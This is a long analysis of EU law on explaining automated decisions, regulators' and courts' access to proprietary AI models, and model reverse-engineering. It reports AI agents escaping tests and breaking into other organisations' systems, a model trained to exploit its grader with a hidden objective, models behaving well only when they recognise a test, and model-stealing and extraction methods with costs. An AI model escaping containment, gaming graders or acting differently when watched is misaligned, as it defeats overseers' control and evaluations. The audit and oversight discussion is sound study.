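### Three replies to the applicant

Suppose that the woman who scored 0.34 applied on 1 December 2026, in a country that has adopted the consumer credit rules, and asks why the lender refused her. One possible reply is vague:

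> We assessed your application with an automated system that considers factors including your financial situation and payment history. Unfortunately, you did not meet our lending criteria.

Everything in the answer may be true, but she can't tell which facts the system used or whether they were correct, so she has nothing to contest. The answer is no better than telling CK that her data had "equal weighting".

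The lender could go to the other extreme:

> Your score is 0.70 − 0.10a − 0.15b − 0.05c − 0.06bc, where a, b and c stand for income, payment history and residence. In your case all three equal 1. We reject scores below 0.50.

This formula reproduces the model's scores for all eight versions of her application. A patient reader could set b to 0, get 0.55 and discover that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. The Court objected to "complex" formulas, so the lender might argue that this one is simple enough. But the letter doesn't say what income or payment history the value 1 represents, and she has to do the work that the lender should have done. A formula for a real model would be far longer.

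A better reply fits on a page:

> We have refused your loan application of 1 December. An automated system made this decision, and no employee has reviewed it. The system learned from the records of past borrowers. It gives each application a score from 0 to 1, and we lend to people who score at least 0.50. You scored 0.34. The system used three facts about you, all of which lowered your score: your monthly income of 1,600 euros, two missed payments and the six months you have lived at your current address. With no missed payments, you would have scored 0.55 and we would have approved the loan. An income of 3,000 euros or five years at your address would not have been enough alone, but both together would have been. The system can misjudge people, especially if a record is wrong. If you think one of these facts is incorrect, or want to tell us more about your situation, you can reply to this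 letter, and an employee who can change the decision will review your application. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

She now knows which data the lender used and how different data would have changed the result, the two things the Court of Justice mentioned. The opening paragraph explains the system's role, as Article 86 would require. The sentence about misjudging people covers the risks mentioned in the consumer credit rules, and the offer of a review covers her right to contest the decision. A lender would still have to add the authority's address and anything national law requires, such as a referral to debt advice where appropriate.

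The letter does not give a percentage for each fact. The Research Institute's template includes the weight of each criterion, but a single figure for missed payments would mislead her because it depends on the method used. Their Shapley value is 0.18, while removing them raises her score by 0.21. It is enough to name the facts that counted against her and the changes that would have reversed the decision.

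Before sending the letter, the lender has to run the altered applications through the version of the model it used to decide her case. If it uses a version retrained since then, the 0.55 may be wrong, and the letter would describe a procedure that the lender did not apply to her. The lender should also keep the results with her file.

If she replies that the missed payments were her bank's mistake and encloses proof, the employee can correct the entry and score the application again. She would then get 0.55 and the loan. If the payments really were late because she was in hospital, a new score won't help, since the model has no input for illness. The employee has to decide whether the reason makes another missed payment unlikely, and should be free to approve the loan despite the score of 0.34.

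## What authorities and courts can demand from a proprietary developer

The refused applicant can't check the figure of 0.55 in the lender's letter because she can't run the model. An authority can require the lender to support the figure with evidence, and in some disputes a court can too. Developers often object that the model is a trade secret, but this objection, though strong against the public, is weak against a regulator.

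### What counts as a trade secret

Directive (EU) 2016/943 protects information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

- people who normally work with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily obtain it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A closed model's weights normally meet all three conditions for a trade secret. A rival that had the weights could run the model without paying for the training, and developers restrict access to them even among their own staff. Training methods can qualify as well, including the mix of data, the settings and the record of what didn't work. Copyright also covers source code, but only as the programmer wrote it, so a developer relies on secrecy to protect the ideas. Protection ends once the information is public, so weights that a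 developer has posted online are no longer a trade secret, and neither is a method it has described in a paper.

The Trade Secrets Directive gives a developer a claim against people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose its secrets, but the developer cannot rely on it to withhold those secrets from an authority with the legal power to demand them. Article 1 preserves such powers, and Article 3 makes disclosure lawful when the law requires it.

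There is also a practical reason to show inspectors more than the public. Publishing the weights would permanently destroy the trade secret, but an inspector bound by confidentiality can examine them and leave it intact. The public therefore gets only an outline. For most Annex III systems, an EU database will contain a short description of the data the system uses and its "operating logic", usually with the instructions for use. Individuals fall between the two, because an authority or court decides how much protected material they may see. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) describes this arrangement as preserving confidentiality through procedure.

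### Documents, data and code of high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU rules, supervise most high-risk AI systems. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally its financial supervisor.

Article 74(12) of the AI Act entitles these authorities to "full access" to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their task. They can ask for remote access instead of copies. An official could use the lender's old loan records to check whether the training data already reflected worse treatment of some groups.

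Access to source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the authority must give reasons, and both of these conditions must hold:

- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems;
- it has exhausted the tests and checks that the data and documentation allow, or they have proved insufficient.

To examine a neural network, an authority may need the weights rather than the code, because the weights contain what the network learned. Article 74(13) doesn't mention weights. The legislature did distinguish them from code in Annex VII, which lets notified bodies examine a trained model and its "relevant parameters" as a last resort. A developer could therefore argue that a national authority has no right to the weights.

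Article 74 leaves intact the authority's powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance, including the powers to demand technical information, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. This gives the authority a good argument for access to a product's most important component, because a legislature that lets officials take the product apart can hardly have meant to keep that component from them. The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because there is no sample to take away.

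Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about Annex III systems. Since July, according to Osborne Clarke's markup, these bodies have had to go through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for anything it doesn't have. If the documents don't settle whether a system discriminates, the body can ask for a technical test. In the loan case, officials could run thousands of paired applications through the model.

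National authorities are not ready to use many of these powers. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single contact point for market surveillance was, though the deadline was August 2025, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The requirements that authorities would check don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

### Information about general-purpose models

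Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its least intrusive power, under Article 91, is to request the documentation that developers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in its request, and the developer must answer.

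National authorities can use this route indirectly. If an authority is investigating the CV-screening tool and the firm that sells it can't explain the underlying language model, the authority can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3) to enforce access to the missing information. The AI Office must then pass on within 30 days whatever it considers relevant. The firm can also complain to the AI Office if the model's developer hasn't provided the required documentation.

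### Evaluating the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model to assess compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.

The article mentions access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, spells out what this can involve:

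- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand all of this. A developer might also argue that Article 92 doesn't cover weights, since it doesn't name them. But its phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad, and the Commission couldn't evaluate a model's internal activity without the weights.

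The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise see the test questions and train its next model on them. This creates a security risk, since companies also use logs to detect when someone is copying their model's weights. The regulation allows logging to be switched off only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, and evaluators could reduce the risk by keeping their own logs for the developer to inspect afterwards.

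### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The maximum is 600 million euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion, and 15 million for one with a turnover of 200 million, because 3% would be only 6 million. The Act's general rules on penalties set a lower cap for smaller companies, but Article 101 does not.

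The Commission can impose these fines on a developer that refuses access to a model, sends misleading answers or breaks the underlying rules, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. In urgent cases it can order interim measures first, including keeping a model off the market.

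### What authorities must keep confidential

Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to protect trade secrets has exceptions, taken from the trade secrets directive, for whistleblowing and some other public interests.

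Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission have the same duty. The Commission must look at their security arrangements, and at any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to a particular expert.

Developers also have to justify their claims to secrecy. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require the developer to give reasons for each document and provide a version with the secrets blacked out. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer that claims everything is a trade secret therefore risks losing protection for information that is actually secret.

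### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus did not change Articles 91 to 93, but it strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the products built on models. When the same company or group develops both the model and the system, the AI Office is now the provider's only supervisor. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the same-developer rule include systems from regulated financial institutions, so a regulated lender would keep its national supervisor even if it had trained its own language model.

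For systems within this remit, the new Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The Office can also order the company to preserve data and documents and to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" its AI systems.

That last power is the closest the AI Act comes to letting an official demand an explanation from a developer. The article doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. A developer that has never worked out why its system behaves as it does can only report what it knows, and it could be fined up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover for a made-up answer. A company that ignores an inspection or an order for information faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office can also recover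 the costs of establishing a breach.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each headed "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

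The next requests concerned two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That question is closely related to interpretability, because if a model's written reasoning reveals less, investigators have to rely more on its internal activity.

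Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers both statements. In these two cases, the Commission has used the mildest of its powers and announced no evaluation or fine.

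The Act may not cover the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach for this reason. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. Even if the exemption applies, the Commission needs facts to establish that, such as whether another version of the models was already on sale.

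Critics want stronger enforcement. An open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, which Uuk summarises, urges them to ensure that the Commission follows up its information requests with its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines. It also calls on the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Staffing may decide the matter. A study by Pour Demain, one of those groups, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

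### Explaining a platform's algorithms

Article 40(3) of the Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithms when the Commission or the responsible national authority asks. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order these companies to give access to their databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep documents. It can appoint outside experts to help.

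Testing is an important item on that list. A platform that says its recommendations don't favour extreme content has to explain how it checked.

The Commission used powers of this kind against the social network X. On 17 January 2025, during an investigation into the platform, it asked X to provide internal documents about its recommendation system and recent changes to it by 15 February. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year, and requested access to some of its commercial APIs so that officials could examine content moderation and how accounts go viral. Internal documents show what the company meant the algorithm to do, and data from the platform helps officials check what it did. The preservation order matters because a company can replace a recommendation system within days, after which nobody can test the old one.

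On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to the Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The additional duties take effect four months after a company is notified, so OpenAI should be subject to Article 40(3) from around the end of the year. Officials could then ask it to explain how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources. The Act doesn't define how detailed an explanation of a large language model's "logic" has to be, and OpenAI doesn't have a full account to give.

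### Court-ordered disclosure about defective products

Courts get involved when somebody claims compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to transpose it. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

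For an opaque model, that would often be impossible without the manufacturer's records. Under Article 9, a claimant who makes her claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. If the effort is proportionate, the court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which a disk containing a billion weights would not be.

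Article 10 then helps claimants with several presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during normal use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Finally, if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A recital gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

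### A developer who can't explain a failure

In a hypothetical case, a woman wears an insulin pump that went on sale in 2027. A neural network uses her blood sugar readings to set how much insulin the pump releases. On most nights it releases no more than 2 units in an hour. One night it releases 9 units although her blood sugar is normal, and she wakes up in hospital. She sues the manufacturer.

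The claimant's hospital records and the pump's display make her claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to hand over the logs, the software version and the test reports. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective, and she does not have to prove the defect herself.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer hands over everything. Its engineers feed the saved readings into the same version of the network and get 9 units again, but they can't say why. The directive doesn't require them to find out, because Article 9 covers only evidence the manufacturer has. The manufacturer may have to compile and organise that evidence, but it isn't withholding evidence if it fails to provide an explanation that nobody has produced.

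The court can still decide the case. A nine-unit dose at a normal reading may well be an obvious malfunction. If the manufacturer disputes that, the claimant's expert can vary the saved readings, as the lender did with the loan application. If the dose jumps whenever the sensor loses its signal for three minutes, a defect is likely, even though the test doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the network. Dangerously low blood sugar is also typical of an insulin overdose.

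The manufacturer can't rebut this by saying "We don't know why it happened", but it might do so with evidence that the wearer had entered a large meal by mistake. Unless national law excludes the defence, the manufacturer also isn't liable if the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be explained, and a simple test with an interrupted signal would have revealed it. Being unable to explain its network therefore hurts the manufacturer's case more than the claimant's, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to study its model before an accident.

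### Claims about refusals and discrimination

The refused loan applicant can't use this directive, because it covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not a lost loan or discrimination. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in other claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

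Discrimination law gives some help to claimants who can't see how a decision was made. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered an employer whose pay system was so opaque that nobody could tell how it set wages. The Court held that once a woman had shown that women earned less on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job candidate has no right to see the employer's file, but that a court may treat a refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

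Both cases matter to an employer that uses the CV-screening tool, because it can't defend itself by pointing out that the model is closed and belongs to somebody else. The candidate will have difficulty getting the statistics, because she has only one rejection and a test like the one with 500 pairs of CVs requires access to the tool.

### How much access an evaluation needs

The powers above range from reading a document to handling the weights, and researchers disagree with developers about how much access evaluators need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal activity and gradients. Outside-the-box access covers the code, the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

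"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that queries alone can give misleading results, because an auditor can't try every input. With access to gradients, the auditor can search much more efficiently for inputs that produce harmful outputs. Internal access also helps the auditor find the cause of a fault, and the developer's documents show where to look.

Later experiments support them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined models from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Even with the best removal methods, the knowledge came back within 16 steps of further training. An evaluator who could only chat with the models could have concluded that it was gone. Attacks that changed the models' weights or internal activity also helped predict how well new attacks through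 ordinary prompts would work.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate the altered Haiku model described earlier, which had learned to exploit its grader. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which had only API access, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and since the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the training data may have mattered more.

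Developers' main objection is security. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards indefinitely, because the developer can't revoke the copy. Every additional person and computer with access creates another opportunity for theft, and a small audit firm may be easier to break into than the developer. Access to the internals can also reveal an architecture that competitors would like to know about. Some developers add that evaluators should test the product people actually use, with its filters switched on. That is reasonable for evaluating how the product affects its customers, but not for evaluating dangerous capabilities, since a thief would remove the filters.

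The security objection justifies controlling access, but not refusing it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tools on the weights through an interface that prevents downloads. For more sensitive work, auditors could use secure rooms at the developer's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, much as financial auditors examine accounts. This is slower, and a dishonest auditor can still leak what they learn, though the developer already takes that risk with its own researchers.

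*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels of access to a model and to information about it. It also points out that evaluators often get too little time. Standard levels would make results easier to interpret, because "no dangerous behaviour found" means something different after a week of queries than after two months with the weights.

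The right level depends on the question:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the CV tool reject more people who mention parental leave? | Queries, in large numbers |
| Has the developer removed a dangerous capability, or only hidden it? | Further training of the model, at least through an interface |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | Internal activity, alongside queries |
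| Where did a fault come from, and did the developer know? | Training data, internal test results and staff |

A discrimination authority can therefore do much of its work without the model's weights, but the AI Office will sometimes need them. Starting with queries to the model also helps protect the developer's secrets, but the authority needs to be able to ask for more if the answers don't settle the question.

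### Who can see what

The table covers a high-risk system and includes differences for general-purpose models. "If relevant" means the court finds disclosure necessary and proportionate. The court can also restrict who sees the material.

| Information | Public | Deployer | Authority | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, inputs and operating logic in outline | Usually, in the EU database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
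| Instructions for use | Usually, in the EU database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation and test reports | No | By contract | Yes | If relevant |
| Training data | Only a summary, for general-purpose models | By contract | Full access where necessary | If relevant |
| Logs | No | Those it controls | On a reasoned request | If relevant |
| Source code | No, unless published | By contract | As a last resort; for general-purpose models, if an evaluation needs it | If relevant, probably through an expert |
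| Weights | No, unless published | By contract | Disputed; for general-purpose models, if an evaluation needs them | If relevant, probably through an expert |

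## When outsiders reverse-engineer a proprietary model

A rival company or an independent researcher has no power to demand a developer's weights. But anyone who can send inputs to a model and see the outputs can learn a lot about it, and can copy it exactly if it is simple enough.

### Copying a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

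With d inputs, the model has d + 1 unknown numbers (d weights and a constant). Each exact score gives an outsider one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to work them all out.

Suppose the loan model had no extra deduction for missed payments combined with a recent move. It would then be linear, and a rival would need only four queries:

| Application | Score | What the rival learns |
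|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 0.70 | The starting point |
| Same, but income of 1,600 euros | 0.60 | 1,400 euros of income are worth 0.10 |
| Same, but two missed payments | 0.55 | Each missed payment costs 0.075 |
| Same, but six months at the address | 0.65 | 54 months are worth 0.05 |

The rival could now calculate anyone's score. Logistic regression is no safer, because the formula ln(p / (1 − p)) turns its probability p back into the original sum.

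The invented model does have the extra deduction, so a rival who assumed it was linear would score some applicants incorrectly. An applicant with the reference applicant's income, two missed payments and six months at her address would get 0.50 from the rival's copy, which would approve the loan. The real model gives her 0.44 and refuses it. The rival would discover the mistake by testing a few combinations of inputs.

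Explanations can reveal much more about a model than scores can. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one gradient reveals all d weights, and one score is then enough to work out the constant.

Shapley values are almost as revealing, because a rival who knows the reference applicant can calculate a linear model's weights from them by simple division. A single letter would reveal the whole model if it gave the applicant's score, the exact Shapley value for each fact and the reference applicant's details. Disclosing those details therefore helps rivals copy the model, although it also makes the explanation easier to check.

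### Copying larger models

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues reverse-engineered models on commercial services that let customers train and query models. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. On BigML's service, they used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree trained on German credit data. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

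Scores made this easy because they carry more information than the predicted class alone. When the services returned only the class, the researchers needed up to 100 times more queries, but their copies still agreed with the originals on over 99% of possible inputs for several types of model.

Two years later, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measured how much explanations speed up copying. It proved that for a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons, the number of gradients needed grows roughly with h × log h, regardless of d. With ordinary scores, the number of queries grows at least with d × h. For a network with 100 inputs, gradients therefore cut the number of queries by a factor of very roughly 100, because each gradient contains 100 numbers instead of one.

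The proof assumes exact gradients and a particular kind of network. The researchers also tested a more general method on datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, and it also needed far fewer queries than copying a model from its predictions. They concluded that a company offering standard heat maps through an API would effectively reveal its model.

Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. This final layer turns a model's internal state into scores for possible next words. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

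One layer is a small part of a large model. A later paper, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), says that attacks of this kind recover isolated components, such as the final layer, the hidden instructions or the method for choosing the next word. Its own results are theoretical and concern much simpler language models.

Companies that want the abilities of a competitor's model usually don't need its weights, because they can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers turned these into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation can transfer selected skills, but not everything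 a leading model can do.

### The conflict between explanation and secrecy

The more exact an explanation of a model is, the more it helps someone copy the model, which gives developers a reason for secrecy. Milli and colleagues add two more: people may game a model they understand, and a model can leak information about its training data.

The severity of the conflict depends on how many explanations are given and who chooses the inputs. The one-page letter proposed earlier for the refused applicant contains two exact scores, 0.34 and 0.55, and shows whether three other versions of her application would have passed. That reveals a lot about a model with three inputs, but almost nothing about one with thousands of parameters. She can't request a thousand letters about invented people without making false applications.

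A business customer can send thousands of invented applications through an API and get an explanation for each, which could help it copy the model. Providers therefore have good reason to be careful with automated explanation services. The risk of copying is a weak reason, however, for sending a refused applicant a vague letter.

Readable models are the most exposed to reverse-engineering. For example, a lender that tells customers how many points they lost for each fact will eventually reveal its scorecard. The lender may decide that this doesn't matter much, because a rival with the scorecard still lacks the loan records needed to update it.

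### Protective measures and their costs

If the lender rounds scores to one decimal place, a rival learns less from each query. But an applicant refused with a score of 0.45 would be told she scored 0.5, the pass mark. Disclosing only the decision avoids this contradiction, but then she cannot tell whether she narrowly missed the pass mark or fell far below it.

Hiding the scores also gives limited protection if queries are cheap. In 2016, Google charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries for access to customers' models. If hiding the scores forced a rival to send 100,000 queries instead of 1,000, the cost would rise from 50 cents to 50 dollars.

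The lender could give fewer reasons, mentioning only the missed payments. The applicant would not learn that a higher income and a longer stay at her address would together have been enough. She also couldn't notice an error in either of those facts. Leaving out data that the system used is also legally risky under *Dun & Bradstreet*.

**Limits on requests** barely affect an ordinary applicant, who needs only one explanation, but they can seriously hinder an auditor. The earlier test with 500 pairs of CVs takes 1,000 runs, so a limit of 50 a day would stretch it to 20 days, during which the developer might change the model.

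Per-account limits also do little against a determined company. Anthropic said in early 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude (Jenkins, 2026, *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed.

*Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) suggests adding slight noise to a model's responses to make them less useful for copying. Adding noise to explanations for affected people is a bad idea because they are entitled to know the procedure "actually applied" to them. Noise can also ruin an audit. If a developer mistakes a researcher for someone copying the model and secretly alters the answers, the researcher may report a bias that real users never encounter, or miss one that they do.

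**Watermarks.** The same paper recommends embedding patterns in a model's outputs to help its developer recognise a stolen copy. A watermark needn't make an answer less useful, but it only helps after someone has copied the model.

**The lender can give different audiences different levels of detail.** It can send the applicant a few statements it has checked against the model, give business customers fuller attributions under a confidentiality agreement, and let authorities run their own tests. This protects the model with the least loss of accuracy, since nobody receives a false or imprecise explanation. But an applicant who distrusts the lender can't check the statements herself and has to persuade an authority or a court to do it.

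For most lenders, combining separate levels of detail with limits on automated requests makes more sense than degrading every explanation. Milli and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure of explanation quality, so the best trade-off is hard to calculate.

### Trade secret law

EU law does not treat reverse-engineering as theft in itself. Under Article 3(1)(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, available in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, a person may lawfully acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product. The product must meet one of these conditions:

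- its owner has made it available to the public;
- it is lawfully in the possession of the person studying it, who is "free from any legally valid duty" to limit the acquisition of the secret.

A company can take apart a rival's coffee machine to see how it works if it bought the machine, but not if it borrowed it under an agreement not to open it.

It is unclear how this applies to a model on someone else's server. A user of an online model receives answers but does not possess the model in any ordinary sense. The first condition seems more promising, since anybody can sign up for a public chatbot. On a literal reading, the words about a valid duty apply only to the second condition, so a ban on reverse-engineering in the terms of use wouldn't matter for a product available to the public. Recital 16 supports the opposite reading, because it accepts reverse-engineering of lawfully acquired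 products "except when otherwise contractually agreed".

Jenkins sees no obvious reason to treat prompting a public AI service differently from other reverse-engineering. She also doubts that outputs can be secret if thousands of users see them. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view under US law. It calls API access "possession with strings" and argues that the freedom to reverse-engineer protects people who own a product outright, not those who accept conditions and then break them.

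The two sides also disagree about what the secret is. Someone who trains a student model on a teacher's answers never obtains the teacher's weights, and the student's weights are different. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, which also concerns US law, sets out a broader theory that the secret is everything the model has learned. That theory is hard to reconcile with the freedom to study products, because a buyer gets to see a product's abilities.

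A developer's claim may therefore be stronger for a small model than for a large one. Four queries would reveal the linear loan model's secret formula exactly, whereas millions of answers from a chatbot don't reveal its weights.

How someone gains access also matters. Article 4, which Arcidiacono (2016) quotes, makes it unlawful to acquire a secret through unauthorised access to files containing it, or through other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". Breaking into a server is clearly unlawful under this rule, and opening thousands of accounts under false names might be too.

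### Whether weights are a computer program

Copyright law contains a second freedom to study products. It comes from the Software Directive, the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), and three of its articles matter here:

- Under Article 5(3), a person with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works while running it, to find out the ideas behind it.
- Article 6 permits decompilation, which means turning a program back into readable code, if this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with others. Nobody may use the results for other purposes.
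- Article 8 makes contract terms that contradict these rights "null and void".

The Court of Justice confirmed in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) that a licensee may study a program in this way, and that copyright doesn't protect what a program does. In *Top System* (2021), it added that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program as far as necessary to correct errors, subject to any conditions in the contract. It is unsettled whether a discriminatory credit score would count as such an error.

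All these rights concern computer programs. The code that runs a model is a program, but the weights may not be. They might count because the directive covers programs "in any form" and the weights determine what the computer calculates. However, the weights are numbers that another program reads, and no person wrote them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* argues that even if a model counts as a program, copyright won't protect it unless someone can validly claim to be its author.

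Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, calls copyright in weights doubtful and notes that no judgment of the Court of Justice has established it. The guide's view of the main components, with Jenkins's view of outputs, is roughly this:

| Component | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, if original, but not for what it does | If kept secret |
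| Architecture | Not the abstract design | If kept secret |
| Weights | Doubtful | If kept secret |
| Outputs | Often none, and the developer usually passes any rights to the user | Hard to argue, since users see them |

*Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) examines another possibility, that the EU's special right in databases protects a model's weights. A database has to consist of independent items, but a single weight means nothing without the others. The right also covers only investment in obtaining or checking existing data, and training arguably creates new data.

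Weak copyright protection can both help and hurt people who want to study a model. If the weights are not a program, the developer has no software copyright to enforce, but a researcher can't use Article 8 to invalidate a contractual ban on studying them. The Court of Justice reached a similar result for databases in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). It held that the owner of an unprotected database could restrict its use by contract, because the user rights in the Database Directive applied only to protected databases.

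Article 5(3) may not cover people who use a model through an API, because it protects someone with a right to use "a copy" of a program, and they never receive one. Recital 14 is broader, because it refers to a person with a right to use a program, without mentioning a copy, but recitals can't extend an article very far. A firm that downloads a model or installs scoring software on its own computers is in a much better position. An API user hardly needs a copyright exception, because sending a query doesn't copy the program, but the contract may still stop that user.

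### Terms of use

Developers' terms are often broad. According to Jenkins, Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit reverse-engineering, automated access and using the service to develop competing products, including by training models. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms also restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions.

If the Software Directive applies, Article 8 overrides a contractual ban on observing, studying and testing the model. It doesn't override a ban on training a competing model, because Article 5(3) only covers learning the ideas behind a program. If the directive doesn't apply, either ban is valid unless another law limits it. Consumers can challenge unfair standard terms, but a researcher or company using the service for work isn't a consumer, and Jenkins considers it debatable whether these terms are unfair. She suggests that competition authorities should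 look closely at such restrictions if the developer has significant market power.

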